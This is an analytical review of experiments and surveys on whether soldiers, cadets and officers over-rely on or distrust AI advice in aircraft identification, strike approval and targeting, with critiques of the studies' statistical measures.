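In the fitted curve, people with no AI background and people with the most both switch about 20% of the time. According to the theory, the first group is averse to AI and the second relies on it appropriately, but the switching rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

The design of the experiment makes the ambiguity especially severe. The advice was right at random, so it contradicted participants in about half the rounds, however skilled they were. Two participants could both give the right first answer 53% of the time, the average in practice, but differ in how they use the advice. One has perfect judgement and switches only when she is wrong and the adviser is right. She switches in 23.5% of rounds and ends with 76.5% of her answers right. The other flips a coin whenever the adviser disagrees with him. He switches in 25% of rounds and ends with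 51.5% right. Their switching rates differ by only 1.5 points, far less than the five-point rise in the fitted curve.

Later writers have sometimes drawn conclusions that the curve can't support. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that the most common measure of automation bias was agreement with wrong advice. They note that Horowitz and Kahn instead counted how often people changed their answers. But they still describe the people with the most AI knowledge as having the most balanced reliance, and conclude that greater AI literacy makes appropriate reliance possible. That may be true, but a fall in switching is not evidence for it, because people who had simply become stubborn would also switch less.

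A better test would count only the rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues later ran a regression of this kind on young adults and cadets and found no measurable link between AI background and following wrong advice. But they did not include a squared term, so they could have missed a pattern in which following wrong advice first rises with AI background and then falls.

### Testing, trust, difficulty and practice

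People relied more on an adviser whose testing sounded thorough, as Horowitz and Kahn expected, but the effect was small. Participants switched 1.7 percentage points more often for a well-tested AI than for an unfinished one, and 1.6 points more for a well-tested human analyst.

People with above-median trust in AI switched substantially more when the AI was described as having completed its testing, but the description made little difference to those with below-median trust. If soldiers behave the same way, publishing a system's test results would mostly influence those already inclined to use it.

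Participants switched their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred the AI when testing was incomplete. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may regard even an unfinished algorithm as better than a human who is still learning.

The preprint's regression covering every round links AI advice to 4.5 percentage points more switching, but this is not evidence that people follow an AI more readily than a person. The model has 90,160 observations, and only 80,158 rounds included advice, so it apparently counts 10,002 rounds in which nobody had the chance to switch. The comparison group would then combine rounds with human advice and rounds with no advice. Even if participants switched 23% of the time for both kinds of adviser, including the rounds without advice would create a gap of about 4.6 points.

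The result for general trust in AI is harder to interpret. Respondents rated seven statements about AI; 46% agreed that it is, on balance, more accurate than humans, and 43% called it dangerous. In the raw averages, people with the least trust were the most reluctant to switch, as Horowitz and Kahn had predicted. But in the regression on AI background, the coefficient for "normalized AI sentiment" is negative (−0.274) and only weakly significant. It is unclear from the label whether a high score means a favourable view of AI. If it does, the coefficient contradicts the prediction, so the evidence on trust is less secure than the evidence on described testing.

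Difficulty had about twice the effect of described testing. Participants switched 3.5 points more often in the harder rounds under AI advice, and 4.1 points more under human advice. This could be sensible, since they could not always check the answer themselves in those rounds. But the harder rounds always came last, so tiredness or growing habit could explain some of the increase.

Participants who had done well in practice changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The perfect scorers also paid more attention to the adviser's description, switching about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for an unfinished one. But when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, participants switched about 24% of the time, whatever their practice score.

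Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score to measure self-confidence because participants had seen how well they did. The distribution of scores supports this reading. If everyone had guessed, the mean would have been 2.5 and the standard deviation 1.12. The actual figures were 2.65 and 1.21, so most of the differences between participants were probably due to luck. Someone who happened to get five right would have gained confidence without having much more skill, and then rejected more advice, which fits the prediction that self-confidence reduces reliance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how real skill at identifying aircraft changes the use of advice.

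### Accuracy among unconfident participants

The best evidence that AI background improves judgement comes from participants who did badly in the practice task. Horowitz and Kahn classed people as low in self-confidence if they got two or fewer of the five practice aircraft right (below 60%). The share of their answer switches that went from wrong to right, rather than right to wrong, rose from about 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most.

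A participant who switched answers blindly would score 50%. If first answers are no better than guesses and the advice is right half the time, half of the adviser's contradictions are corrections and half are mistakes. To score 70% under the same conditions, a participant has to follow right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. That requires telling good advice from bad, an ability the switching curve cannot show.

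However, the measure leaves out every case in which a participant kept their first answer. Someone who accepted only one of ten good recommendations could score 100%, despite severe algorithm aversion. The result therefore suggests that unconfident people with more AI background made fewer commission errors for each useful correction, but it does not show that they accepted enough good advice.

Participants' initial accuracy also matters. If some low scorers confused the features of friendly and enemy aircraft and were wrong 70% of the time at first, blind switching would also give them a score of 70%. Probably few people had both a high AI background and a poor practice score, so a few who made this mistake could move the group's average.

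The improvement, if it is real, could have a cause other than knowledge of AI. People who program or work with technical systems may learn a visual rule faster than others. After a poor start in practice, they may have learned the wing and tail shapes during the test. They could then have spotted wrong advice from either an algorithm or an analyst by looking at the aircraft.

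## The comparison of West Point cadets with the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young people who had taken it in 2022. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often. The researchers cautiously attribute this difference to military education and exposure to AI. However, the cadets were also far better at recognising the aircraft, and AI background did not predict who made the errors. The other main finding was that cadets reject correct advice about as often as the public does, but this is probably due to a counting problem.

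### The two samples

The cadets came from an introductory international relations course that is compulsory at West Point. The course director emailed 529 of them and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course for completing the survey, and 44.6% did so. Because everyone takes the course, the invitation reached cadets in every subject, but those who completed the survey may have been more conscientious or more interested in AI than those who didn't.

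The researchers compared the cadets with everyone in the nine-country survey who was 25 or younger and had attended university. This made the groups similar in age and education, but they still differed greatly in other ways.

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| Women | 57% | 28% |
| Education in science or engineering | 36% | 59% |
| Accuracy in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
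| AI knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| AI background (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Answers changed after advice | 23% | 14% |

The groups also differ in nationality. The comparison sample includes young people from China, France, Japan and Russia, and the main regression does not control for country. Using only the American respondents would have removed this difference, but it would have left only about 80 people if the nine countries contributed equally.

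### How often each group followed wrong advice

The main test uses only the easier rounds in which an AI gave the advice. Young members of the public followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%), and the cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9%). If every trial were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but the trials are not fully independent because each person contributed about two on average.

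A regression that allows for this by holding constant AI background, beliefs about AI, practice accuracy, age and sex also found a gap, but with much higher commission error rates, at 18.2% for the young public and 8.3% for the cadets. The rates are higher mainly because the regression counts only trials in which the advice was wrong. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easy AI trials, including those with right advice, where a commission error was impossible.

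About half the advice in this experiment was wrong, or roughly 796 of the public's trials and 258 of the cadets'. Dividing the errors by these numbers shows that the public followed the software roughly 18.0% of the time when it was wrong, and cadets 7.8%. These rates are almost the same as the regression's figures, so the statistical controls changed little.

The size of the cadets' advantage is uncertain because they made only 20 errors. In the regression, their odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times the public's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.81, so the true difference could be very large or fairly modest.

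### Counting rejected advice

Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than the public, but found almost no difference. They coded 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice. They concluded that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice, and that both groups are much more prone to aversion than to automation bias.

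Both conclusions depend on whether the analysis left out trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so including those trials would have inflated the aversion figures.

Judging by the number of trials, the analysis very likely included agreements with the AI as well as disagreements. The public sample had 702 people, each of whom played five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice. The expected number of easy AI trials is therefore 1,560, and the analysis has 1,592. For the cadets, the expected number is 524, and the analysis has 516. An analysis limited to disagreements would have had about half as many trials.

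If about half the advice was right, the public "rejected" the correct advice in 718 of roughly 796 trials and the cadets in 229 of roughly 258, or about 90% in each group. Rates that high are hard to believe unless many of these rejections were actually agreements.

A better measure is one minus relative AI reliance, which covers only trials with a wrong first answer and right advice. Let $u$ be the share of right-advice trials in which participants switched to the advice, and $a$ the share of first answers that were right. The corrected rate of aversion is then

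$$1-\frac{u}{1-a}$$

The counts above give a $u$ of about 0.11 for the cadets and 0.10 for the public, so the corrected rate depends heavily on how accurate the first answers were.

| Accuracy of first answers | Aversion, young public | Aversion, cadets |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 80% | 77% |
| 65% | 72% | 68% |
| 77% | 57% | 51% |

If each group was as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, the public rejected 80% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake, and the cadets rejected 51%. The public may have been more accurate than in practice, since they followed wrong advice about twice as often as right advice. People who cannot tell right advice from wrong would do this if about 65% of their first answers were right. At that accuracy, the public would have rejected 72% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake, still well above the cadets' 51%.

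So the cadets may have been less averse after all, as the researchers predicted. But the estimate for the cadets is fragile because it depends on only about 29 trials in which they switched to correct advice. If they had happened to get ten more or ten fewer trials with correct advice, their figure of 51% would have been roughly 37% or 67%.

The same correction strengthens the main finding. A participant whose first answer is wrong already agrees with the wrong advice, so the advice cannot make them switch from a right answer to a wrong one. When the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the cadets would have switched about 10% of the time (assuming 77% of their first answers were right) and the public about 28% (assuming 65%).

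Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem with their measure. Someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. Better counting would not solve this. The researchers suggest letting participants actively dismiss a recommendation, which would distinguish the two reasons more clearly.

### Responses to the adviser's description

Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and 4.6% when told that it was still being tested and trained. The young public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets have learned "justified confidence", West Point's term for trust that matches a system's real accuracy.

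These switching rates are about half the 14% and 23% in the paper's summary of the samples, so the two sets cannot be measures of the same thing. Including the rounds without advice would not explain the gap, since it would lower the public's 23% only to about 20%. Leaving out the harder rounds would not explain it either, if difficulty matters as little here as it did in the full nine-country sample. The cadets switch less in both sets, but rates from different sets are not comparable.

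The cadets' response to the description was sensible, but the adviser's accuracy did not depend on the description, so the response does not show that their trust matched its accuracy. In the field, responding this way would help only if the claims about testing were true and the tests resembled the conditions of use. An officer who relies on a system because it passed trials in the desert could badly misjudge it in a forest.

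Skill at the task could also explain the cadets' response. Horowitz and Kahn found that members of the general public with perfect practice scores had a gap of about four percentage points under AI advice. The cadets' gap was 3.9 points across AI and human advisers together, so civilians who did well in practice responded similarly without any military education.

Cadets also treated the AI and the human analyst almost identically, switching 6.5% of the time for the AI and 6.1% for the human. If lessons about the weaknesses of AI had made them cautious, they would probably have been warier of the AI than of the human. Their caution seems to apply to advice in general, which fits confidence in what they saw better than knowledge of AI. General training in decision-making could also explain it.

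### The cadets' place on the earlier curve

According to Kahn and colleagues, the cadets are further along the hypothesised curve than the public, towards the end where reliance matches accuracy. Whether this is true depends on the version of the curve. The cadets' mean of 0.41 is well past the peak of the raw averages (a little over 0.2) but almost exactly at the peak of the fitted curve (about 0.42), where reliance is highest.

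The comparison is approximate because the index changed. Kahn and colleagues weighted its parts equally and added education in science or engineering to the experience part. The new weights make little difference to the averages, since the old ones would give the cadets about 0.39 and leave the young public at 0.25. The change to the experience part is harder to correct for.

Even so, the fitted curve cannot explain the cadets' behaviour. It predicts a switching rate of 24.6% at the cadets' score of 0.41 and 23.9% at the public's score of 0.25, so the cadets should have switched slightly more than the public. They switched far less, at 14%, which is below the lowest point on the curve.

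AI background had no clear effect in the regression on wrong advice either (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116), and the gap between cadets and the public remained after controlling for it. The regression could not have detected an effect that rose and then fell as AI background increased, but the study provides no positive evidence that cadets avoided errors because they knew more about AI.

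### Skill at identifying aircraft

The most obvious rival explanation is the cadets' skill. They were 77% accurate during practice, so they could often tell when the advice was wrong. The young public was only 52% accurate and had little besides the adviser's description by which to judge the advice.

The regression controls for practice accuracy but cannot rule this out, because five practice aircraft are too few to measure anyone's skill well. As in the full nine-country sample, luck probably explains most of the variance in the young public's practice scores (about four-fifths). The regression finds no measurable link between practice accuracy and following wrong advice (−0.067, with a standard error of 0.120), and still shows a large difference between the groups.

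Suppose that a cadet and a civilian student each get three of the five right. The regression treats them as equally skilled, but the cadet is probably better at the task. The average cadet gets nearly four right, so this one probably had some bad luck, while the student may have been guessing and done slightly better than average. Because the score is a poor measure of skill, controlling for it leaves much of the real difference in skill uncontrolled, and the regression attributes the effect of that difference to West Point.

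A longer practice session would largely solve the problem. With 40 aircraft instead of five, luck would affect scores much less, and researchers could compare cadets and civilians who were equally good at the task. They could also train the civilians until they reached 77%. If the civilians then followed wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did, military education would explain little of the original difference between the groups.

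### Ability, effort and the three-year gap

West Point's selective admissions could explain the gap even if its teaching had no effect. In *Thinking Fast Slow and Artificial*, a series of experiments in which participants could consult an AI assistant, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Participants deferred to the assistant more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or had lower fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Kahn and colleagues did not control for intelligence or enjoyment of thinking. Cadets admitted through a demanding process may already have been less prone to automation bias when they arrived.

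Differences in effort may also matter. The public scored near chance in the untimed practice rounds, which suggests that many of them were not trying very hard. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people in these experiments with the assistant were far more likely to override wrong AI advice when they received incentives for accuracy and immediate feedback on each answer. The paper itself adds that faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. The cadets had no such incentive, because they earned bonus points for completing the survey, not for correct answers. But the head of their course had asked them to take part, and the task was close to their future profession, so they may have taken it more seriously than members of a survey panel did.

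The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took theirs in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training.

The first reason is sound for recognising aircraft, but the experiment also measures how people respond to advice from an AI, which could well have changed. The second applies better to the average adult than to university students, who are the comparison group here. The researchers attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. A student in 2025 had probably seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer, and this alone could make cadets and civilians alike more careful. The third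 reason assumes what the comparison is supposed to test.

The same doubt applies to the cadets' opinions of AI. The table shows net agreement, which is the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about AI | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +72.5 | +87.7 |
| It is exciting | +61.6 | +79.5 |
| It is dangerous | +16.2 | +36.2 |
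| It is sinister | +6.9 | −32.8 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | +26.6 | −6.9 |

The cadets are both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the public, and these differences largely cancel out in the overall trust score (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public). The most useful difference is that cadets doubt AI's accuracy much more than the public does, and an army that tracked only the overall score would miss it.

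The cadets' doubt about AI may come from West Point or from three years of using chatbots. It may also come partly from the experiment, since the questions followed ten rounds of unreliable advice. Cadets who could identify the aircraft had a better chance of noticing the errors than people who were guessing, and noticing them may have lowered the cadets' opinion of AI.

### What the comparison implies about training

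Kahn and colleagues did not assign participants to receive training or go without it, so the comparison cannot show whether the differences come from what West Point teaches or from the kind of people it admits. They say that establishing the cause is beyond the scope of their paper, but they regard the results as initial evidence that, with proper training and habituation, military personnel are more likely to use AI safely and effectively.

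The Defense One article *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* went further and presented the effect of training as an established result. It also described the adviser as a chatbot and said cadets checked the tool's own confidence indicators. The adviser in the experiment was a short written message, and the only sign of its reliability was a sentence the researchers wrote about testing.

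Horowitz was more careful when he spoke to Defense One, saying that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". He added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thinks it shows the way forward for the US armed forces. A sergeant who learns to use a targeting system in a unit may be ten years older than the cadets and may have had none of their teaching about AI. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers, mid-career and late-career officers, and other branches of the military. Any of these groups could be more or less prone to either error.

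The experiment also leaves out most of what an army can do about automation bias. Kahn argues that armed forces may manage AI better than companies do because they control how their people use it, through testing, doctrine, organisational rules and rigorous training. The cadets worked alone on a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, with no commander, standing procedures or previous experience of the system. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how they would behave in a headquarters where the procedure was to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues propose studying this with team experiments in a laboratory.

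The existing data could help narrow down the explanations. The main test used only advice from the AI, but participants received wrong advice from human analysts about as often. If cadets outperformed the public by the same margin when a human was wrong, their knowledge of AI would be unlikely to explain their advantage. A larger margin with the AI would suggest that they have learned something specific about machines.

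## Experiments and surveys with serving soldiers and officers

The West Point cadets put nobody at risk when they misidentified an aircraft. Researchers in Israel, Australia and the United States have asked military personnel about the use of force, where a mistake could kill someone. Their findings suggest scepticism of AI rather than automation bias. However, these results are fairly weak evidence against automation bias, because only the Australian researchers clearly gave participants wrong advice and recorded how they responded.

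### Strike approvals in Israel

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare*, was published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The replica copied the real system's interface and functions, so participants saw something much closer to a working tool than the short written message in the aircraft task.

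*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, describes a plan to have participants assess intelligence about targets from either AI or human analysts in simulated decisions. The researchers wanted to know whether personnel would defer more to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or less because of its limitations and doubts about who is accountable for its mistakes.

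In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property), but more detailed information eliminated it. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, calls this strong evidence of algorithm aversion and adds that explanations led participants to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

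Shereshevsky gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The size matters because even small differences can be statistically significant in a large sample. If 1,000 people were split evenly between two groups and each person made one decision, a gap of about six percentage points would be statistically significant.

The result differs from the one at West Point, where cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI and a human analyst. The higher stakes are a plausible reason, since the Israeli participants were warier of the AI when more civilians stood to be harmed. The tasks also differed, because the cadets could look at the aircraft themselves, whereas a commander approving a strike often has to rely on other people's reports of what is in the building.

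The only information on how participants' backgrounds affected their decisions is second-hand, from a reader's comment on Schneier's post that cites results from the paper's tables. According to the comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. The comment links technological literacy to how confident participants were in their decisions, not to how often they approved strikes. Even if the comment is accurate, these results do not test Horowitz and Kahn's curve, because they do not show whether the gap between AI and human sources grew or shrank as participants knew more about AI.

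### When refusing a strike is correct

A lower approval rate is not an error in itself, because in some cases the right decision is to hold fire.

A simplified rule shows how the Israeli pattern could arise without any bias. Suppose that a strike has military value $M$ if the intelligence is right and none if it is wrong, and that it causes civilian harm $C$ either way. Let $r$ be the probability that the intelligence is right. The strike is worth approving only if

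$$rM > C, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > \frac{C}{M}$$

Suppose a commander believes a human officer's intelligence is right 90% of the time and the AI's 80% of the time. If the expected harm is 30% of the military value, both sources are reliable enough to justify a strike, so he approves both. If it is 85%, only the officer's intelligence is reliable enough, so he refuses the strike that the AI recommends. His opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, but it affects his decision only when the expected harm is high. Real commanders differ in how they weigh harm against value, so across a large group the gap in approval between the two sources would widen gradually as expected harm rose.

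The law of armed conflict does not reduce to this formula, but the example shows why researchers need to know how accurate each source was before they can say which group made the mistakes. If the commander is right about the two sources, his refusals are correct. If the AI is as reliable as the officer, the same refusals are algorithm aversion. It is also possible that both sources are right 80% of the time and he trusts the officer too much. All three cases would produce the same gap in approval rates.

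The effect of more detailed information fits the idea that participants used the source as a clue to the quality of the evidence. Someone who receives only a conclusion has to guess how good the evidence is, and may reasonably assume that an officer checked it more carefully. If they also see the intercepted call, the vehicle's movements and the date of the last sighting, they can judge the evidence directly, so it matters less who compiled it.

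This is encouraging for the design of targeting software, but closing the gap does not show that participants made better decisions. The gap could close because they approved more of the AI's strikes or fewer of the officers'. The earlier research on written explanations also found that people may follow explained advice more often whether or not it is right. According to the comment on Schneier's post, the scenarios with added source data belonged to the second experiment. If the researchers compared that experiment with the first, differences between the two groups of participants could explain some of the change.

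### Wrong advice, deadlines and the number of targets

Shereshevsky reports that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that the study can show that people defer less to an AI than to a human officer, but not whether they defer too much to both.

Participants can appear averse to an algorithm and still make many commission errors. Suppose that human officers propose 100 strikes and an AI proposes another 100, that 30 in each set are based on mistaken intelligence, and that participants approve 90 of the officers' strikes and 80 of the AI's. Participants favor the officers by ten points, but only 70 of the AI's strikes were sound, so they must have approved at least 10 mistaken ones. If they refused strikes without regard to whether the intelligence was right, they would have approved about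 24 of the AI's 30 mistaken strikes.

To measure those errors, researchers must insert wrong advice, known as seeded errors, and see whether the user catches it. For example, the system might identify a clinic as a command post even though the file contains a recent photograph of patients at the door. Shereshevsky and the abstract mention no such test.

The experiments are also weak evidence of how officers decide under time pressure. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias predicts the most errors when an operator has other tasks and the software has usually been right. A participant in a simulated decision has neither a queue of other targets nor weeks of experience with the system. Another comment on Schneier's post quotes a passage from the paper about press reports that Israeli operators approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. These reports do not necessarily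 conflict with the experiments, because the same officer could be sceptical of an AI's recommendation when he has time to think and approve it with little scrutiny at the end of a long shift. People may also take more care when they know researchers are studying them.

Software can also produce far more recommendations than people can. Shereshevsky describes a hypothetical in which a human-led process identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If commanders approved 90% of the human-identified targets and only half of the AI-generated ones, they would authorise 90 strikes from the first group and 9,125 from the second. He worries that lawful strikes could multiply in this way and cause enormous destruction. The same arithmetic applies to mistakes, since commanders who are quite averse to an algorithm may still approve more wrong strikes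 in total than they would have without it.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

An Australian team tested how people respond to wrong information from AI. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes experiments in August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers from all three services at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Most were in their third year, and almost half had taken a university course in military ethics. They had not yet served as officers, but they knew shooting scenarios from their training.

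Each participant played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Under the rules, they could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they were warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

The clips showed two scenes. In the first, a stranger in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the second, a man or woman holding a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had no labels. In others, the researchers drew boxes around objects and labelled them, correctly or incorrectly, to imitate recognition software. Participants' decisions counted as correct if they followed the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict.

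Neither correct nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants decided correctly, in either scene or at either video resolution. Dobos and colleagues conclude that participants relied on what they saw for themselves.

How well this worked for them depended on the scene. The article reports coefficients, which convert to approximate probabilities if the model is an ordinary logistic regression. For the clearer videos of the cabin, the starting value is 0.84 and a camera lowers it by 1.72, giving log-odds of −0.88, or a 29% chance of a correct decision. The other figures come from the same calculation, with the remaining features at their average.

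| Scene and object | Correct decision, higher resolution | Correct decision, lower resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin, rifle | 93% | 82% |
| Cabin, camera | 29% | 14% |
| Passer-by, gun | 96% | 98% |
| Passer-by, phone | 94% | 87% |

In the passer-by scene, participants were nearly always right, so a label had little room to improve their decisions. In the cabin scene, they shot the person with the camera about 70% of the time in the clearer videos and 86% of the time in the less clear ones. A correct label should have been very useful there, but it made no detectable difference. Dobos and colleagues describe the correct choices in their scenarios as obvious, which seems inconsistent with the cabin results.

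The most natural reading is that the gunners neglected good advice and shot people they should have spared. They may instead have seen the camera clearly and still regarded a stranger walking towards their colleagues as a threat, since a correct label for the object would not show what the stranger intended.

The estimates are also imprecise. In the clearer videos of the person with the camera, participants made correct decisions an estimated 29% of the time with correct labels and 27% with incorrect ones. The standard errors are large enough that the true advantage of correct labels could be nearly 20 percentage points. That 81 people were too few to detect anything but a large effect is a safer conclusion than Dobos and colleagues' claim that the labels had "no real impact".

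Participants were warned from the start that the labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that this warning may have led some of them to ignore the labels altogether. The warning was accurate but gave participants no way to tell which labels to doubt, so the easiest response was to treat them all alike. Participants could also see the person for themselves, and people tend to prefer what they see to information from an unfamiliar device.

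Dobos and colleagues also discuss the fear that people will rely on a machine because it lets them share the blame if something goes wrong, which they call moral buffering. Neither set of experiments supports this fear. The labels in the Australian experiments did not measurably change what participants did, and the Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike on the AI's information. A human intelligence officer may be better to share the blame with, since he can answer for his assessment at an inquiry. But nobody in a simulation faces an inquiry, so these experiments are a poor test of how the prospect of blame affects decisions in war.

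### Trust among American war-college officers

The largest body of research on officers measures their opinions of AI rather than how they act on its advice. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students may become the next generals and admirals. He published the full results in January 2026.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment, a survey that shows people hypothetical products or policies whose features vary at random. Officers read about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength. Each description combined nine features: the platform, its purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, civilian deaths, friendly soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country used the technology. Each officer read nine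 descriptions and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5 for each. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the average rating.

He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.25 equals one point on the original scale.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
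| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Use for gathering intelligence | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. The fall of 0.31 is about one and a quarter points on the five-point scale, almost three times the difference that maximum precision made. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Another wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems that operate without a human to hold accountable.

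The officers trusted shared control most, at 0.68, and gave lower ratings to both fully autonomous systems (0.59) and manually operated ones, so their trust did not simply rise with the degree of human control. Autonomy reduced trust especially when the system carried out strikes. Trust averaged 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference well within chance, so what mattered was having some regulation.

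Neither the platform nor the other country's use of the technology made a clear difference. Some officers wrote that they felt less confident if China had adopted the technology, because China might also have found ways to counter it, but this did not show up in the ratings.

In an earlier commentary on the survey, *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko wrote that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines. The ratings show less doubt than this suggests. Averages were between 0.59 and 0.70, or about 3.4 to 3.8 out of 5, on the trusting side of neutral. The average fell to 0.47, below the midpoint, when civilian deaths were highest. Individual officers could still be very sceptical, and one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Acting on this view regardless of the evidence would be algorithm aversion.

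The main text of the article does not give the number of officers who took part, but the margins of error allow a rough estimate. Average trust under maximum precision has a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.73. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.27, an interval of that width would require about 100 officers, and more if each officer tended to give similar ratings throughout. A sample of that size can easily detect the effect of civilian deaths but is much less reliable for small differences between groups. The officers answered consistently, and when Lushenko repeated a scenario at the end of the survey, their two answers agreed 87% of the time.

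A more serious problem is that the descriptions included how many civilians had died and how much the system had helped the mission, so the officers knew the results before they rated their trust. A commander deciding whether to accept a recommendation does not yet know the results. The large effect of civilian deaths may therefore show that officers disapprove of a system that has killed many civilians, rather than that they would doubt its next recommendation.

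The article also draws conclusions about strategic decisions, such as those leaders make during a crisis, from a scenario about battlefield technology. In *Trust but verify*, the version of the commentary published by the Modern War Institute, Lushenko described the same survey as a study of willingness to work with AI on the battlefield. He argues that senior officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level of war, and invites researchers who disagree to test explicitly strategic scenarios. His argument is reasonable for precision and legal oversight, but less convincing for advice about an enemy's intentions, where the system's precision is hard to measure.

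### Differences by rank, service and country

Lushenko found that trust varied by rank only "to a limited degree", which he attributes to a strong professional culture among senior officers. He gives no figures by rank in the main text. His sample is also poorly suited to detecting such differences, because most of the officers were between 36 and 55 and had served for decades. Colonels and lieutenant colonels may agree with each other about AI but disagree with the lieutenants and sergeants who operate it. The article also does not compare Army officers with Navy officers.

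Officers' political views may matter more than their rank. Those who thought Congress should approve the military's use of AI trusted it more, by 0.14. This difference was larger than the effect of precision but only weakly significant. Lushenko suggests that approval by politicians may help protect commanders from blame when a system fails.

Cadets and senior officers seem to hold fairly similar views on three aspects of military AI. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) notes that researchers often expect junior personnel, including cadets, to trust AI more because they grew up with computers. In a later article, Lushenko cites this paper as agreeing with his finding that service members do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. He also cites it as evidence that service members distinguish between AI on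 the battlefield and AI in the war room, and that they care whether its use complies with the law.

Both older and younger personnel may be sceptical of AI. Lushenko argues that senior officers may distrust it because military organisations are cautious about technology that threatens established missions. He also cites research in which people born between 1997 and 2007 were sceptical of AI. Neither point establishes how often older or younger personnel would follow a wrong recommendation.

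There is less evidence from other countries. Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior British officers on courses at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. According to Lushenko, those officers based their attitudes to AI on largely the same factors as the Americans did, whether the decision was tactical, operational or strategic. This suggests that the American results do not depend on American politics alone, but the two armed forces train and fight together, so officers in a less similar country might answer differently. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025, but asked mainly whether military AI is ethically acceptable, which is a separate question from whether officers think it works well.

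The American, British and Finnish surveys and the Australian experiment covered officers or future officers, so they leave out most of the sergeants and junior analysts who would do much of the daily work with a system such as Maven. Of these studies, only the Israeli experiments describe their participants more broadly as military personnel, but without results by rank they cannot show whether conscripts and battalion commanders respond to AI in the same way.

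### What stated trust can predict

Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition includes both an attitude and an action, but the survey measured only the attitude. The officers had no system to use and no advice to accept or reject.

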